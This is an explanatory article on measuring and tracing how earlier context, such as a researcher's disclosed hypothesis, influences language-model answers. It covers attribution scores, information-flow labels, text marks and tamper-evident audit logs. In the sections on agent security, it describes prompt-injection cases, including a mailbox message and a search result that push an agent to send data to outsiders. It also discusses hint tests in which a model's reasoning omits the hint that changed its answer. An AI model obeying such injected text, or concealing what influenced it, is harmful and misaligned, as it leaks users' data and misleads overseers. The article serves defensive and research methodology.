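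Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace such indirect influence with a method they call CAGE. It scores each piece of generated text against everything before it, including text the model has already generated. It sets negative scores to zero, scales the rest so that they add up to 1, and treats them as links in a graph. The influence of one piece of text on another is the sum over all paths between them, and the influence along a path is the product of its links. If A is the table of direct scores, the table of total scores is:

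A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

For the interview, suppose the direct scores for turn 12 are 0.3 for the disclosure at turn 5, 0.5 for the reply at turn 6 and 0.2 for everything else. Suppose also that the disclosure's score for the reply at turn 6 is 0.8. Its total score for turn 12 is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, more than twice its direct score.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences. They counted how many of the necessary sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. Adding the graph improved this coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method, by 40% on average, but coverage stayed below one half in 16 of the 20. When they removed sentences in order of their scores, the graph versions predicted the effect on the response better in every comparison they report.

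The method was tested within single responses. In an interview, its graph would miss any influence that passes through the researcher's next question, because it treats the researcher's messages as fixed starting points.

Two of the method's assumptions also matter for contamination. Setting negative scores to zero hides any message that made the answer less likely, such as a request to stay neutral. Scaling the scores to add up to 1 attributes the whole answer to the context, even if the model would have given the same answer without it. A score of 0.7 is therefore 70% of the context's influence, which may be very small in total.

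### Cheaper ways to get the scores

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires the probability of the response for every subset of the context, and 20 turns have more than a million subsets. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor that looks up similar passages in the context. This predictor's exact Shapley values are quick to calculate, but they describe the lookup and may not describe the language model. In tests by Trinh and colleagues with Llama 3 8B, TokenShapley's LDS was between 0.12 and 0.39, far below ContextCite's.

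Another approach is to learn from past removals. A language model contains many attention heads, each of which assigns weights to earlier tokens when the model produces the next one. Simply averaging these weights works for some models and fails badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, noticed that some heads are much better guides than others. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

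score of part *i* = Σ θₕ × (attention that head *h* pays to part *i*)

AT2 learns the values of θ by removing random parts of the context in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as good as those from many removals. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per response, so AT2 requires less computation in total after roughly 2,000 responses. Training AT2 would be worthwhile for something like Anthropic's automated interviews, with hundreds of conversations and several answers in each, but not for one researcher with a dozen transcripts. Because AT2 learns to predict the effects of removal, it can be expected to have the same weaknesses as removal.

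AT2 also needs access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a commercial model don't have. The method in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) needs only the probabilities of the tokens in the response, which some commercial services provide. It chooses each new subset of the context based on earlier results, so it wastes fewer runs on parts that clearly don't matter. It needed up to 30% fewer queries than existing methods for similar quality. Where a service returns only text, Wang and colleagues suggest generating a new answer for each shortened context and measuring how many words and phrases it shares with the original. This is close to replaying the conversation, but with a cruder way of comparing the answers.

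How few runs could be enough? Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give a mathematical answer for leave-one-out scores. Each part of the context gets a dial that runs from fully present to fully masked. Their algorithm turns many dials at once in random proportions, measures how the output responds to small changes, and works out the effect of masking each part alone. To estimate every score to within an error proportional to ε, it needs on the order of

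√(log(1/ε)) / ε

calls to the model. The length of the context does not appear in the formula. For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constant factors, that is about 215 calls, whether the context has a thousand parts or a hundred thousand. Each call costs more than an ordinary run, because it also computes derivatives. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

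The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which roughly means that complicated interactions between many parts have little effect. Their experiment found results consistent with it, but tested only one question about 12 short paragraphs, on a model with a billion parameters. They note that removing each paragraph in turn might have been faster. Better estimates of leave-one-out scores also don't solve the problem of repetition. If two statements of the hypothesis each have a true score of 0, the algorithm will efficiently and accurately estimate both scores as 0, making it look as if neither statement matters.

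For now, these methods are probably best used in an interview to choose which turns to replay. A high score is a reason to test an unexpected passage, but a disclosure is still worth testing when its score is low, especially if the model has repeated the disclosure since.

### When the model would have said it anyway

A part can also score low because the model already learned its content in training. If the model has learned that a certain setting makes a server insecure, removing a passage containing this fact will barely change the answer, so the passage gets a very low score even though it supports the answer.

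Trinh and colleagues created this situation deliberately by training three models on a set of cybersecurity documents, and they compared the attribution scores before and after training. The benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three relevant passages from the training documents and three from documents the models had not seen.

After training, the scores shifted downwards for three of the four attribution methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM, and changed only slightly for TokenShapley. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the passage rankings before and after training agreed at between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33, so the lowest agreement was hardly better than chance. The new knowledge may have changed the rankings, or they may have been unstable to begin with, and scoring the same model twice would show which.

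The researchers also adapted each method to predict whether a passage's content came from training or was new to the model. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is close to what one should expect, because they used only questions that the trained model could answer correctly with no context. The model didn't need any of the six passages, including the new ones, so removing a passage would reveal little about where its content came from.

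Trinh and colleagues call the scores unfaithful, arguing that a passage that supports the answer should get credit even if the knowledge also exists elsewhere. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already described the same behaviour as unintuitive but consistent with what their scores measure. The disagreement is largely about what the scores are for. A low score is misleading if it is meant to show whether a document supports the answer, but correct if it is meant to show whether the document changed the answer.

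A researcher checking for contamination wants to know whether the document changed the answer. If the hypothesis at turn 5 gets a low score because the model would have reported unease anyway, then the hypothesis did not contaminate the report. But the report still may not be independent of the hypothesis, since the model may have learned from its training data that people expect models to be uneasy. To interpret a low score, the researcher also needs the probability of the answer with no earlier conversation. If that probability is high, training or the question itself is enough to explain the answer. If it is low and every part of the context also scores low, several parts probably repeat one another.

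### Asking the model what influenced it

The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model which passages it used. Wang and colleagues tested this by numbering the passages and prompting the model to cite those that supported its output, which took two or three seconds per document. On the documents with the malicious instruction inserted five times, its precision was between 0.21 and 0.25, about as low as leave-one-out's. In a second set of tests, where the inserted passages contained false information that led the model to a wrong answer, its precision was between 0.61 and 0.74, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for TracLLM.

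The wording of the request may explain much of the gap between the two sets. A false statement supports a wrong answer, so a model that cites it is doing what the prompt asked. But an instruction to output a particular answer causes that answer without supporting it, so a model could reasonably leave it out. The malicious text can also interfere with how the model cites. These figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

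A model that writes out its reasoning can be tested without asking it what influenced its answer. Researchers give the model the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes an assessment of "reasoning faithfulness with clues".

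The result of such a test depends on which answers the researcher counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses B on 20 of 100 questions without the hint and on 60 with it, and that its reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of those 60. The disclosure rate across all 60 answers is 50%, but the hint changed only 40 of them, assuming it never steered the model away from B. Among those 40, the rate is 75% if they include all 30 mentions, but only 25% if 20 of the mentions occur on questions where the model would have chosen B anyway. Running each question several times with and without the hint and comparing the answers narrows this range.

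A scorer also has to decide whether the reasoning gives the hint as a reason for the answer or merely mentions it. For example, the reasoning may note that an expert favours B, reject the expert's view and then arrive at B on other grounds.

The researcher also needs to know whether the visible reasoning is complete. For Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic used a smaller model to summarise the longest reasoning, in about 5% of cases, and offered the full version to developers who asked for it. A hint that is missing from a summary may still appear in the original reasoning.

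AT2 can score how much each sentence of a model's written reasoning contributed to the final answer, as well as how much documents did. Suppose a model writes, "The researcher expects unease, but I should answer for myself," and then reports unease. If that sentence had almost no influence on the answer and the hypothesis at turn 5 had a lot, the model noticed the suggestion and probably followed it anyway.

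In an interview, "Did my comment at turn 5 influence you?" is a leading question. The researcher should ask it only in copies of the conversation, including some where a neutral message replaces the comment. If the model reports being influenced by the neutral message just as often, its answers are weak evidence of the comment's effect.

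## Labels that follow text through a conversation

Attribution scores can miss an injection that the model has since repeated in its own words. A label avoids this problem by recording exposure instead of influence. It is a tag on a message that a fixed rule copies to every later reply generated with that message in context. This requires no estimate of influence, but it also labels replies that the message didn't affect.

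Security researchers developed this kind of labelling for software agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending email. An agent summarising a mailbox may find a message telling it to forward private files to a stranger. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels such a message untrusted. Once that text is in the context, FIDES can block any action that requires trusted input, without judging whether the text is an attack.

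### The labelling rule

FIDES needs labels that have an order and a way to combine any two of them. Untrusted ranks above trusted, for example, and anything made from both is untrusted. When several labels are independent of each other, sets work well. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use sets of labels in a small programming language for agents. In the retirement interview, the labels "hypothesis" and "old transcript" give four possible sets:

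∅, {hypothesis}, {transcript}, {hypothesis, transcript}

One set ranks above another if it contains all of the other's elements. The empty set is therefore at the bottom and the full set at the top. Neither {hypothesis} nor {transcript} ranks above the other. The **join** of two sets, written ⊔, is the smallest set that contains both, so {hypothesis} ⊔ {transcript} = {hypothesis, transcript}.

FIDES keeps a running label for the whole conversation. Every message adds its own label to it, and every reply from the model receives the join of everything before it:

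label(reply at turn *t*) = label(turn 1) ⊔ label(turn 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(turn *t* − 1)

| Turn | Message | Its own label | Running label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Opening questions and answers | none | none |
| 5 | Researcher states the hypothesis | hypothesis | hypothesis |
| 6 | Model replies | hypothesis | hypothesis |
| 7 | Researcher asks which part matters most | none | hypothesis |
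| 8 | Model replies | hypothesis | hypothesis |
| 9 | Researcher pastes the old transcript | transcript | both |
| 10 | Model replies | both | both |
| 11 | Researcher repeats the question from turn 3 | none | both |
| 12 | Model replies | both | both |

A join never removes anything, so the running label can only grow. After turn 9 it contains both labels, and every later reply carries them. If the researcher had asked for seven times eight at turn 11, the answer "56" would carry both. Costa and colleagues accept this because their system can't trace precisely which parts of its context a model used.

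This gives the same result as Ohrimenko's definition of taint, but the order makes it easy to check a reply against a stated limit. A claim about the model's unprompted view can use only the replies with an empty label, at turns 2 and 4. A baseline for measuring what the transcript added can also include the replies labelled {hypothesis}, at turns 6 and 8.

The table treats the researcher's questions at turns 7 and 11 as unlabelled. FIDES treats user messages the same way by default. But the researcher wrote turn 7 after reading the reply at turn 6. If the model's unease in that reply prompted the question, the question derives from labelled text and should also carry "hypothesis". The extra label doesn't change the running label here, but it matters if someone later reuses the question in a conversation that is supposed to be clean.

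Labels on messages also cannot cover a message that the researcher decided not to send. Garby and colleagues describe a similar gap in CaMeL, another defence for agents. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If the program changes it only when an account balance is low, an unchanged and unlabelled variable still reveals that the balance is high. Similarly, if a researcher pastes the transcript only when the reply at turn 8 is evasive, an interview without the transcript also depends on that reply. Researchers can remove this dependence by deciding on all the injections before the interview.

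### How often the labels are unnecessary

Label creep is the build-up of unnecessary labels. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how common these labels are in prompts from 2,103 families of open-source software projects. The prompts had slots for inputs such as a user's query or a document, which the researchers filled with plausible text generated by a language model. When four small open models answered the prompts, 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output.

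The labelling rule would therefore have been right about most inputs. It is probably right less often in conversations, because a chat keeps every earlier turn, whereas a programmer usually includes an input for a reason.

Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, is designed to remove the unnecessary labels. It runs a model once over the recorded prompt and output and measures how much attention each input received. A classifier trained on labelled examples then predicts which inputs influenced the output. With the classifier's threshold set to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, Sightline removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model.

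Sightline was also accurate when a prompt repeated a value. When the researchers added two extra copies of a value to a prompt, leave-one-out removal became little better than guessing for some models. Its chance of scoring the real value above an unrelated passage fell from 93–97% to 54–69%, where 50% is guessing. Sightline's chance was at least 99%.

Even with a 1% miss rate, a fair number of the labels Sightline drops should have been kept. Suppose 870 of 1,000 inputs affected the output and 130 did not. Sightline would correctly drop between 57 and 85 labels and wrongly drop about 9, so roughly one in ten dropped labels would be a mistake.

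Interviews also raise the problem of deciding what counts as an effect. Xu and colleagues had three language models judge whether the output visibly reflected an input or followed from a decision based on it. A hypothesis that raises the share of uneasy answers from 35% to 62% may leave nothing visible in any single answer. A tool trained on such judgements could therefore drop the hypothesis label from an answer that the hypothesis had influenced.

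### Keeping the material in a separate conversation

Preventing exposure is safer than removing labels afterwards. When an email or web page would raise the running label, FIDES stores the text elsewhere and gives the main model only a name for it. The main model can use that name to send the text to a colleague without reading it. If the task requires a fact from the text, a separate model with no access to tools reads the text and can return the answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no. The answer keeps its untrusted label, but a policy may still allow its use because a yes or no carries only one bit of information.

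This restriction works better for security than for interviewing. An attacker can't fit a set of instructions into one bit. But if the researcher asks, "Did the older model want its weights preserved?" and passes both the question and the answer "yes" to the interviewed model, the two together contain most of the information the researcher wanted to keep out.

Separation also prevents the interviewed model from commenting on the transcript, and getting those comments was the purpose of turn 10. Separation works best when only the researcher needs the material, for example to compare the older model's answers with the new ones after the interview.

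### Branching from the last clean turn

If the model has to read the material, the researcher can confine the exposure to one branch of the conversation. In the language designed by Garby and colleagues, the "fork" command saves the conversation, runs further steps and then restores the saved version. In one example, they explain a postcode format to a model once, then process three addresses in separate forks so that no address can affect the result for another. Anything the program brings back from a fork keeps its label.

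In the retirement interview, the last turn free of both labels is turn 4. Four branches from there cover every combination:

| What the researcher adds after turn 4 | Label of the final answer |
|---|---|
| The final question only | none |
| The hypothesis, then the question | hypothesis |
| The transcript, then the question | transcript |
| Both, then the question | both |

The third branch supplies an answer exposed only to the transcript, which the original interview lacked. Replacing the missing injections with neutral messages would keep the branches about equally long.

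The main drawback is the number of branches, which doubles with every injection. Five injections need 32 branches without any repeats, and more if their order matters. The clean branches also lose anything useful that the model and the researcher discussed after turn 4.

Garby and colleagues proved that, in their language, information can affect only results that carry its label. The exceptions are that a program can explicitly remove a label, and that someone can infer information from whether the program finishes. The proofs are computer-checked, but they don't cover what a person does outside the program.

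A researcher who has already read the exposed answers might run the clean branch ten times and quote the answer most like them. If 20% of clean runs express unease, the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The quoted answer comes from a clean run, but the exposed answers influenced the researcher's choice of it. Reporting all ten answers avoids this problem.

### Narrowing a label and regenerating the answer

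Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose keeping only the labels of material that measurably influenced the answer. Applied to turn 12, their method works like this:

1. Generate the answer from the full context. Its label is {hypothesis, transcript}.
2. Choose a smaller label, such as {hypothesis}, and keep only the messages that fit within it. This leaves turns 1 to 8 and the question at turn 11. The reply at turn 10 has to go because it carries the transcript label.
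3. Calculate how probable the original answer is in the shorter context. If it is almost as probable as before, accept the smaller label and test whether an even smaller one would do.
4. Generate a new answer from the shorter context, and give the smaller label to that answer.

The new answer can't draw on a message that was not in its context, even if the test in step 3 is wrong. This guarantee applies only to the new answer. A researcher who stops after step 3 and removes a label from the original answer is relying on an influence score, which can be wrong.

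Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two Llama 2 models from 2023. In 20 conversations with search tools where the untrusted text was unnecessary, the smaller model reached the better label 17 times and the larger one 19 times. On 647 harder questions about news articles, the smaller model reached it 57% of the time and the larger one 39%. When the method drops text that the answer needed, the label is still correct but the answer is worse. In conversations where the untrusted text was necessary, leaving it out lowered the answers' similarity to the reference answers by 0.31 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

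The method also requires extra model runs. Two labels need at most three tests, but each additional label can double the number of combinations.

For an interview, narrowing has little advantage over branching. A researcher who regenerates only the answers that pass step 3 selects the cases in which the injection made little difference, and so will underestimate its effect. Regenerating every answer avoids this but amounts to running a clean branch. Narrowing makes more sense when an agent has read dozens of documents and the user just needs an answer they can trust.

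The method can also remove a label while the labelled idea stays in the context. Suppose the question at turn 11 were "Do you still feel uneasy?" The answer might be just as probable without turn 5, so the method would drop the hypothesis label even though the question repeats the hypothesis. Siddiqui and colleagues see a benefit in a similar case, where a trusted source repeats a claim from an untrusted one and the answer then counts as trusted. To keep the hypothesis label on the answer, an interviewer would have to label the question itself.

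### Reconstructing the flows afterwards

All of these remedies need labels from the start or a model that the researcher can run again. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that works from the log of a finished session. It builds a graph of what an agent read, saved and did, then checks whether text from an untrusted source reached a sensitive action, such as sending an email or writing a report. In an interview, the same check would look for a path from the injection to a later answer.

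The tool first searches the output for the source's content. It checks for exact strings and shared wording, then compares the output's meaning with that of the whole source and of short passages from it. In one test scenario, a confidential patient note reappears in a memo in completely different words.

Source text can also change what an agent does without appearing in the output. In another scenario, an agent reads a search result claiming that company policy requires sending all results to an outside address, and it complies. If comparing the texts finds nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action. The model is predicting the result of a replay, which takes less compute than running one but gives weaker evidence.

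Memory can carry text from one session to another. NeuroTaint saves labels with the stored text and restores them when a later session retrieves that text. In one scenario, an agent saves a financial forecast on day one and uses it in a report on day four. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that also restores a saved item's label on retrieval, but uses the label to decide what the agent may do next. Without a record of this kind, a new interview with a model that has stored memory could look uncontaminated when it is not.

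Cai and colleagues knew of no existing benchmark for such flows, so they tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own. Half contained a flow from the source to the action, and NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, also found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain of provenance.

| Evidence needed to find the flow | Scenarios | Found |
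|---|---|---|
| An exact marker string | 15 | 15 |
| Copied wording | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| A match with part of a long source | 15 | 15 |
| A changed decision | 40 | 37 |

Most of the flows NeuroTaint missed had been paraphrased several times. It also raised 16 false alarms in the 200 scenarios without a flow. Overall, it found 93.5% of the real flows (its recall), and 92.1% of its alarms were correct (its precision).

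The precision depends on half of the scenarios containing a flow. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 cases in a real log contain a flow. With the same error rates, NeuroTaint would find about 47 of them and raise 76 false alarms, so only 38% of its alarms would be correct.

Cai and colleagues combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison is weak evidence about labelling. Flagging all 400 scenarios would score 0.67, more than FIDES did. The FIDES baseline flagged none of the 80 scenarios from four of the agent frameworks, perhaps because it did not recognise their tools. FIDES is also meant to block risky actions, not to establish whether a flow occurred.

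NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent to 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models block some attacks before the text reaches the action. The benchmark still counts those scenarios as flows, so its count of missed flows includes some that never happened.

The false alarms are a particular concern for interviews. Most came from outputs that shared a topic with the source or that the model could have produced from general knowledge. In the retirement interview, the transcript and the final answer are both about retirement, so similar meaning is weak evidence that the transcript influenced the answer. A clean branch shows how similar the answers would have been anyway.

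### Marks inside the text

FIDES stores its labels alongside the messages, where the model doesn't see them. Other marks are part of the text, so they can survive when someone copies the text without its records.

| Mark | What it records | After a paraphrase | Visible to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label outside the text | Exposure to a source | Stays, by rule | No |
| Role marker | System, user, assistant or tool | Lost | Yes |
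| Delimiter | Where pasted text begins and ends | Lost | Yes |
| Random string | Exact copying from a source | Often lost | Yes |
| Statistical mark | Which model wrote a passage | Weakens with heavy rewriting | Not as separate text |

Every chat template already includes role markers. They record the role under which the application sent a message, not who wrote it. Šekrst found that removing the markers changed the model's answers.

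Delimiters around pasted material, such as lines marking the start and end of the old transcript, let a program find the exact passage later. Security researchers also use formatting to help models distinguish data from instructions. In an interview, delimiters might make the model less likely to take the older model's "I" as its own. But a delimiter that reads "transcript from a welfare study" would itself be a disclosure. A neutral name such as "Document 1" is better, and the replacement text in the control branch should have the same delimiters.

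NeuroTaint can add a random string, such as "NT-7f3a-9c2e", to a document. If the string appears in a later output, the model has almost certainly copied from that document. If it doesn't appear, the model may still have used the document, because a paraphrase would probably leave out a meaningless string. The model may also detect the string, as GPT-5.2 detected the random filler text in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and identify it as a sign of a test.

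Statistical marks are harder to notice. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent in a group a secret key that slightly changes the probability of each token it generates. Someone with all the keys can score text against each one, find where the best match changes, and work out which agent wrote which part.

With four to six agents, this method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models given only the text assigned at most 32% correctly. The marks also helped identify which agent had caused a failure after the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts. Accuracy was 22–24% with the marks and 0–4% without them, compared with 33–54% on intact transcripts. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens as the text is rewritten more heavily.

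In an interview, such marks could help show whether a reply in the assistant's role came from the model or from the researcher. Short replies would be harder to identify, because the method averages over many tokens. The marks also can't show what the reply's author had read. If the interviewed model paraphrases the old transcript, the paraphrase carries that model's mark, not the transcript's.

A statistical mark changes which words the model chooses, and an interviewer wants to measure those choices. Nian and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy on two sets of maths problems, but a small shift in wording could matter more when a model is choosing between "uneasy" and "uncertain". Before using the marks on the interviewed model, a researcher should ask the same questions many times with and without them and compare the answers.

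## Audit logs for conversations

A label such as "hypothesis" helps other researchers only if they can check what text the model received. To do that, they need an audit log, a time-ordered record of inputs, outputs and settings from which a third party can reconstruct the session. There is no standard log format for research interviews with models, but interviewers can borrow from formats engineers have designed for similar jobs.

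### The vCon provenance draft

A vCon, short for "virtualized conversation", is a file format for stored conversations. It holds the participants, the messages or recordings, any attachments, and analyses such as summaries. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing the format. *vCon Generation Provenance* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) proposes adding records of how a model produced text in the file. Each record describes one model call and belongs to one summary or one model-written turn.

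| Field | What it holds | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider and name, and sometimes a more specific version | Provider and name only |
| Time | When the model generated the text | Yes |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed and similar | No |
| Prompt | The full text, a reference to a template, or a hash | No |
| Inputs | Which parts of the stored conversation the model received | No |
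| Output hash | A hash of the generated text | No |
| Software | The program that made the call | No |
| Registry | Where to find an outside confirmation of the record | No |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-512, which the draft recommends, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. Both parties have to format the text identically before hashing it, or a stray space will look like tampering.

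The inputs field is the most useful for tracking contamination. Suppose the researcher in the retirement interview deletes the old transcript (turn 9) from the context before asking the final question. The record for turn 12 would omit turn 9 but still list turn 10, and the record for turn 10 would list turn 9. A program could follow these lists backwards to find the indirect exposure and apply the labelling rule.

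But the inputs are optional, and a record with only a provider, a model name and a time is valid. Turns written by people get no record. The researcher wrote turns 5 and 9, so the two most important messages in the interview would have no provenance record. The proposal also has no field for why someone added a message. In July, Jonathan Lennox raised a similar point in the working group, noting that human transcriptionists have provenance too and suggesting that the record not be limited to machines (IETF, 2026). Jonathan Rosenberg pointed out that prompts can contain whole transcripts, which requires a more flexible way of listing inputs.

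The draft describes a record as "an assertion, not proof of origin", because the party that generated the text also writes the record. A digital signature shows who vouches for the file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The producer can also submit the signed record to a transparency service, which returns a receipt. McCarthy-Howe writes that this receipt attests that a named model produced a specific output from specific inputs. That claim seems too strong, because the service did not observe the model run and its receipt can show only that someone registered the statement. A signature from the model's provider would be better evidence that the model produced the output.

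The proposal is still an individual submission. In slides for the July meeting, McCarthy-Howe presented the first version and asked whether the output hash should be mandatory and whether the group wanted to adopt the draft. The minutes list no decision. That version expires on 6 December 2026, but a draft can be renewed after it expires. Another McCarthy-Howe proposal, *vCon Lifecycle Management using SCITT* (2025), expired in January 2026 and returned in May as a second version. For now, the fields are more useful to a researcher as a checklist than as a format to build on.

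### Logging tools already in use

Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing language models, comes closer to what an interviewer needs. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, Inspect logs the input messages, available tools, settings, output and completion time of every model call. It also records when it reused a saved answer from a cache instead of calling the model again. This matters for replays, because a hundred runs that reuse the same saved answer amount to one run.

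The log also identifies the software that ran the interview. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists fields for package versions and the exact revision of the researcher's code, with a warning if the code had uncommitted changes. If someone changes a setting during a run, Inspect records the new value, who changed it and when, and has a field for the reason. Researchers can mark a session as invalid in the same way, so the log keeps a record of interviews they decided not to use.

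UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that, by default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for any calls that failed. An interviewer should switch on full logging, because the raw request is the best evidence of what left the researcher's computer, and the default may not save it for a later call such as turn 12. Inspect has no field for injections, but it does have a general-purpose event with a source and free-form data, where the researcher could note that turn 5 disclosed the hypothesis.

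Saving every request takes extra space because each call resends the whole conversation. The six calls in the retirement interview contain 36 messages in total (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 + 11), but only 11 are distinct. Newer versions of Inspect store each repeated message once and compress the file better, which has made logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller.

People mainly use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, to find calls that are slow, expensive or failing. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require only the type of operation and the provider in every record, and recommend including the sampling settings. Messages and system instructions are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. The default log could therefore show a researcher how many tokens the interview used but not what anyone wrote. Even when text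 recording is on, a logging tool may shorten messages, so the researcher should compare the log with a raw request. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) reports that the conventions were still in development in May and that field names could change.

| What an interviewer needs | vCon draft | Inspect | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text sent to the model | Optional | Yes | Off by default |
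| Model requested and model that answered | One name | Both | Both, if available |
| Sampling settings | Optional | Yes | Recommended |
| Why someone added a message | No | Only as a custom note | No |
| A way to detect later edits | Hashes and a signature | An edit history | Left to the storage system |

Inspect's functions for changing scores and tags keep the original value and record who made each change. But Inspect's guide also shows how to load a log, change anything in it and write it back, so the edit history is complete only if everyone uses these functions.

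Logs often seem to be weakly protected against tampering. Wang and colleagues surveyed agent logging and found few reports of logs in which later changes could be detected. They collected their sources by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some well-protected systems.

The survey also classifies links between records by how they were established, which is useful for interviews. Software can record that turn 12 had turn 5 in its context. The researcher can report that the answer at turn 6 prompted the question at turn 7. The claim that the transcript changed turn 12 is an inference. If a log stores all three links as "derived from", readers can't tell that the last two are much less certain.

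A program can score a log on, for example, how far the human directed the conversation, how much they depended on the AI, or how easily an auditor could trace the final text. Such scores might help someone sort hundreds of conversations, but they are of little use for tracking contamination, because a reader can't tell from a high auditability score which answers came after the hypothesis.

### A log entry for turn 5

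The entry below covers the message in which the researcher discloses the hypothesis. The details are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position | Interview 3, turn 5, user message |
| Exact text | I expect models to feel uneasy about this. Do you? |
| Source | Hypothesis 1 in the study plan, version 2 |
| Label | hypothesis |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:07:31 UTC |
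| Added by | Interviewer A, typed by hand |
| Why | Planned before the interview, to compare turns 4 and 12 |
| Hash of the preceding context | 7be1…c40a (system instructions and turns 1 to 4, as sent) |
| Model version requested | example-model-2026-09-14 |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, limit of 1,024 tokens, no tools, memory off |
| Last clean turn | 4 |
| Hash of the previous log entry | e25d…913f |

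The researcher should write the reason for each question before seeing the model's reply, because after reading a surprising answer they may remember the question as more deliberate than it was. If a language model conducts the interview, the "added by" field should list that model and the instructions it received.

The last clean turn depends on where the injection occurs, so the entry for a transcript with an injection at turn 9 would list turn 8. The log should have two entries for the model version, because at turn 5 the researcher knows only which model they requested. The entry for turn 6 should record which model responded.

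The context hash identifies what the model received, so it changes if the researcher removes an old message from the conversation. The hash of the previous entry protects the log, which should still contain the removed message.

The log should also record any praise or disappointment the interviewer expresses, as coders do with child interviews. If a blinded scorer learns which condition they are scoring, the log should record when that happened.

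Even a perfect log entry shows only that the model was exposed to a piece of text, not that the text influenced its output. To measure influence, a researcher has to replay the conversation, starting from the exact text and settings in the log. If the log kept only hashes, the researcher could use them to check a copy of the conversation but could not rebuild it.

### How chained hashes reveal later edits

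In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

H is the hash function and t is the entry number. A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. Starting from a hash of zero, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. Suppose someone changes the second entry from 30 to 31.

| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Edited value | New hash |
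|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 31 | 15 |
| 3 | 45 | 43 | 45 | 50 |
| 4 | 8 | 09 | 8 | 58 |

Every hash from the edit onwards is different, so an auditor who recalculates the chain can see where the mismatch starts. The toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing the third entry to 38 as well would bring its hash back to 43 and make the rest of the chain match again. Real hash functions are designed to make such compensating edits impractical.

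A forger who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, which leaves the new chain consistent. To guard against this, the researcher has to give the final hash to someone else soon after the interview, for instance by emailing it to a colleague at another institution or registering it with a timestamping service. A rewritten log would then end in a different hash from the one the researcher shared.

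The chain can't reveal an entry that was false when the researcher wrote it, or an interview that the researcher never logged. A researcher could run twenty interviews, keep a flawless chain for each and publish only the three they liked. One remedy is to keep a single chain for the whole study and add an entry at the start of every interview, so that discarded interviews leave a record. Researchers could still hide an interview by running it outside the system, but they would have to decide to do so before knowing how it would go.

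Mistakes should be corrected by adding a new entry, which keeps the chain intact. If Interviewer A later notices that the study plan was version 3, not the version recorded, the new entry should refer to the old one and give the reason for the change.

### What the law requires

For decades, clinical researchers have had to preserve original entries when they correct records. The US rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires secure, time-stamped audit trails for records covered by FDA regulations, and changes must not obscure what was recorded before. The current ICH guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), also calls for corrections to be traceable and to leave the original entry visible.

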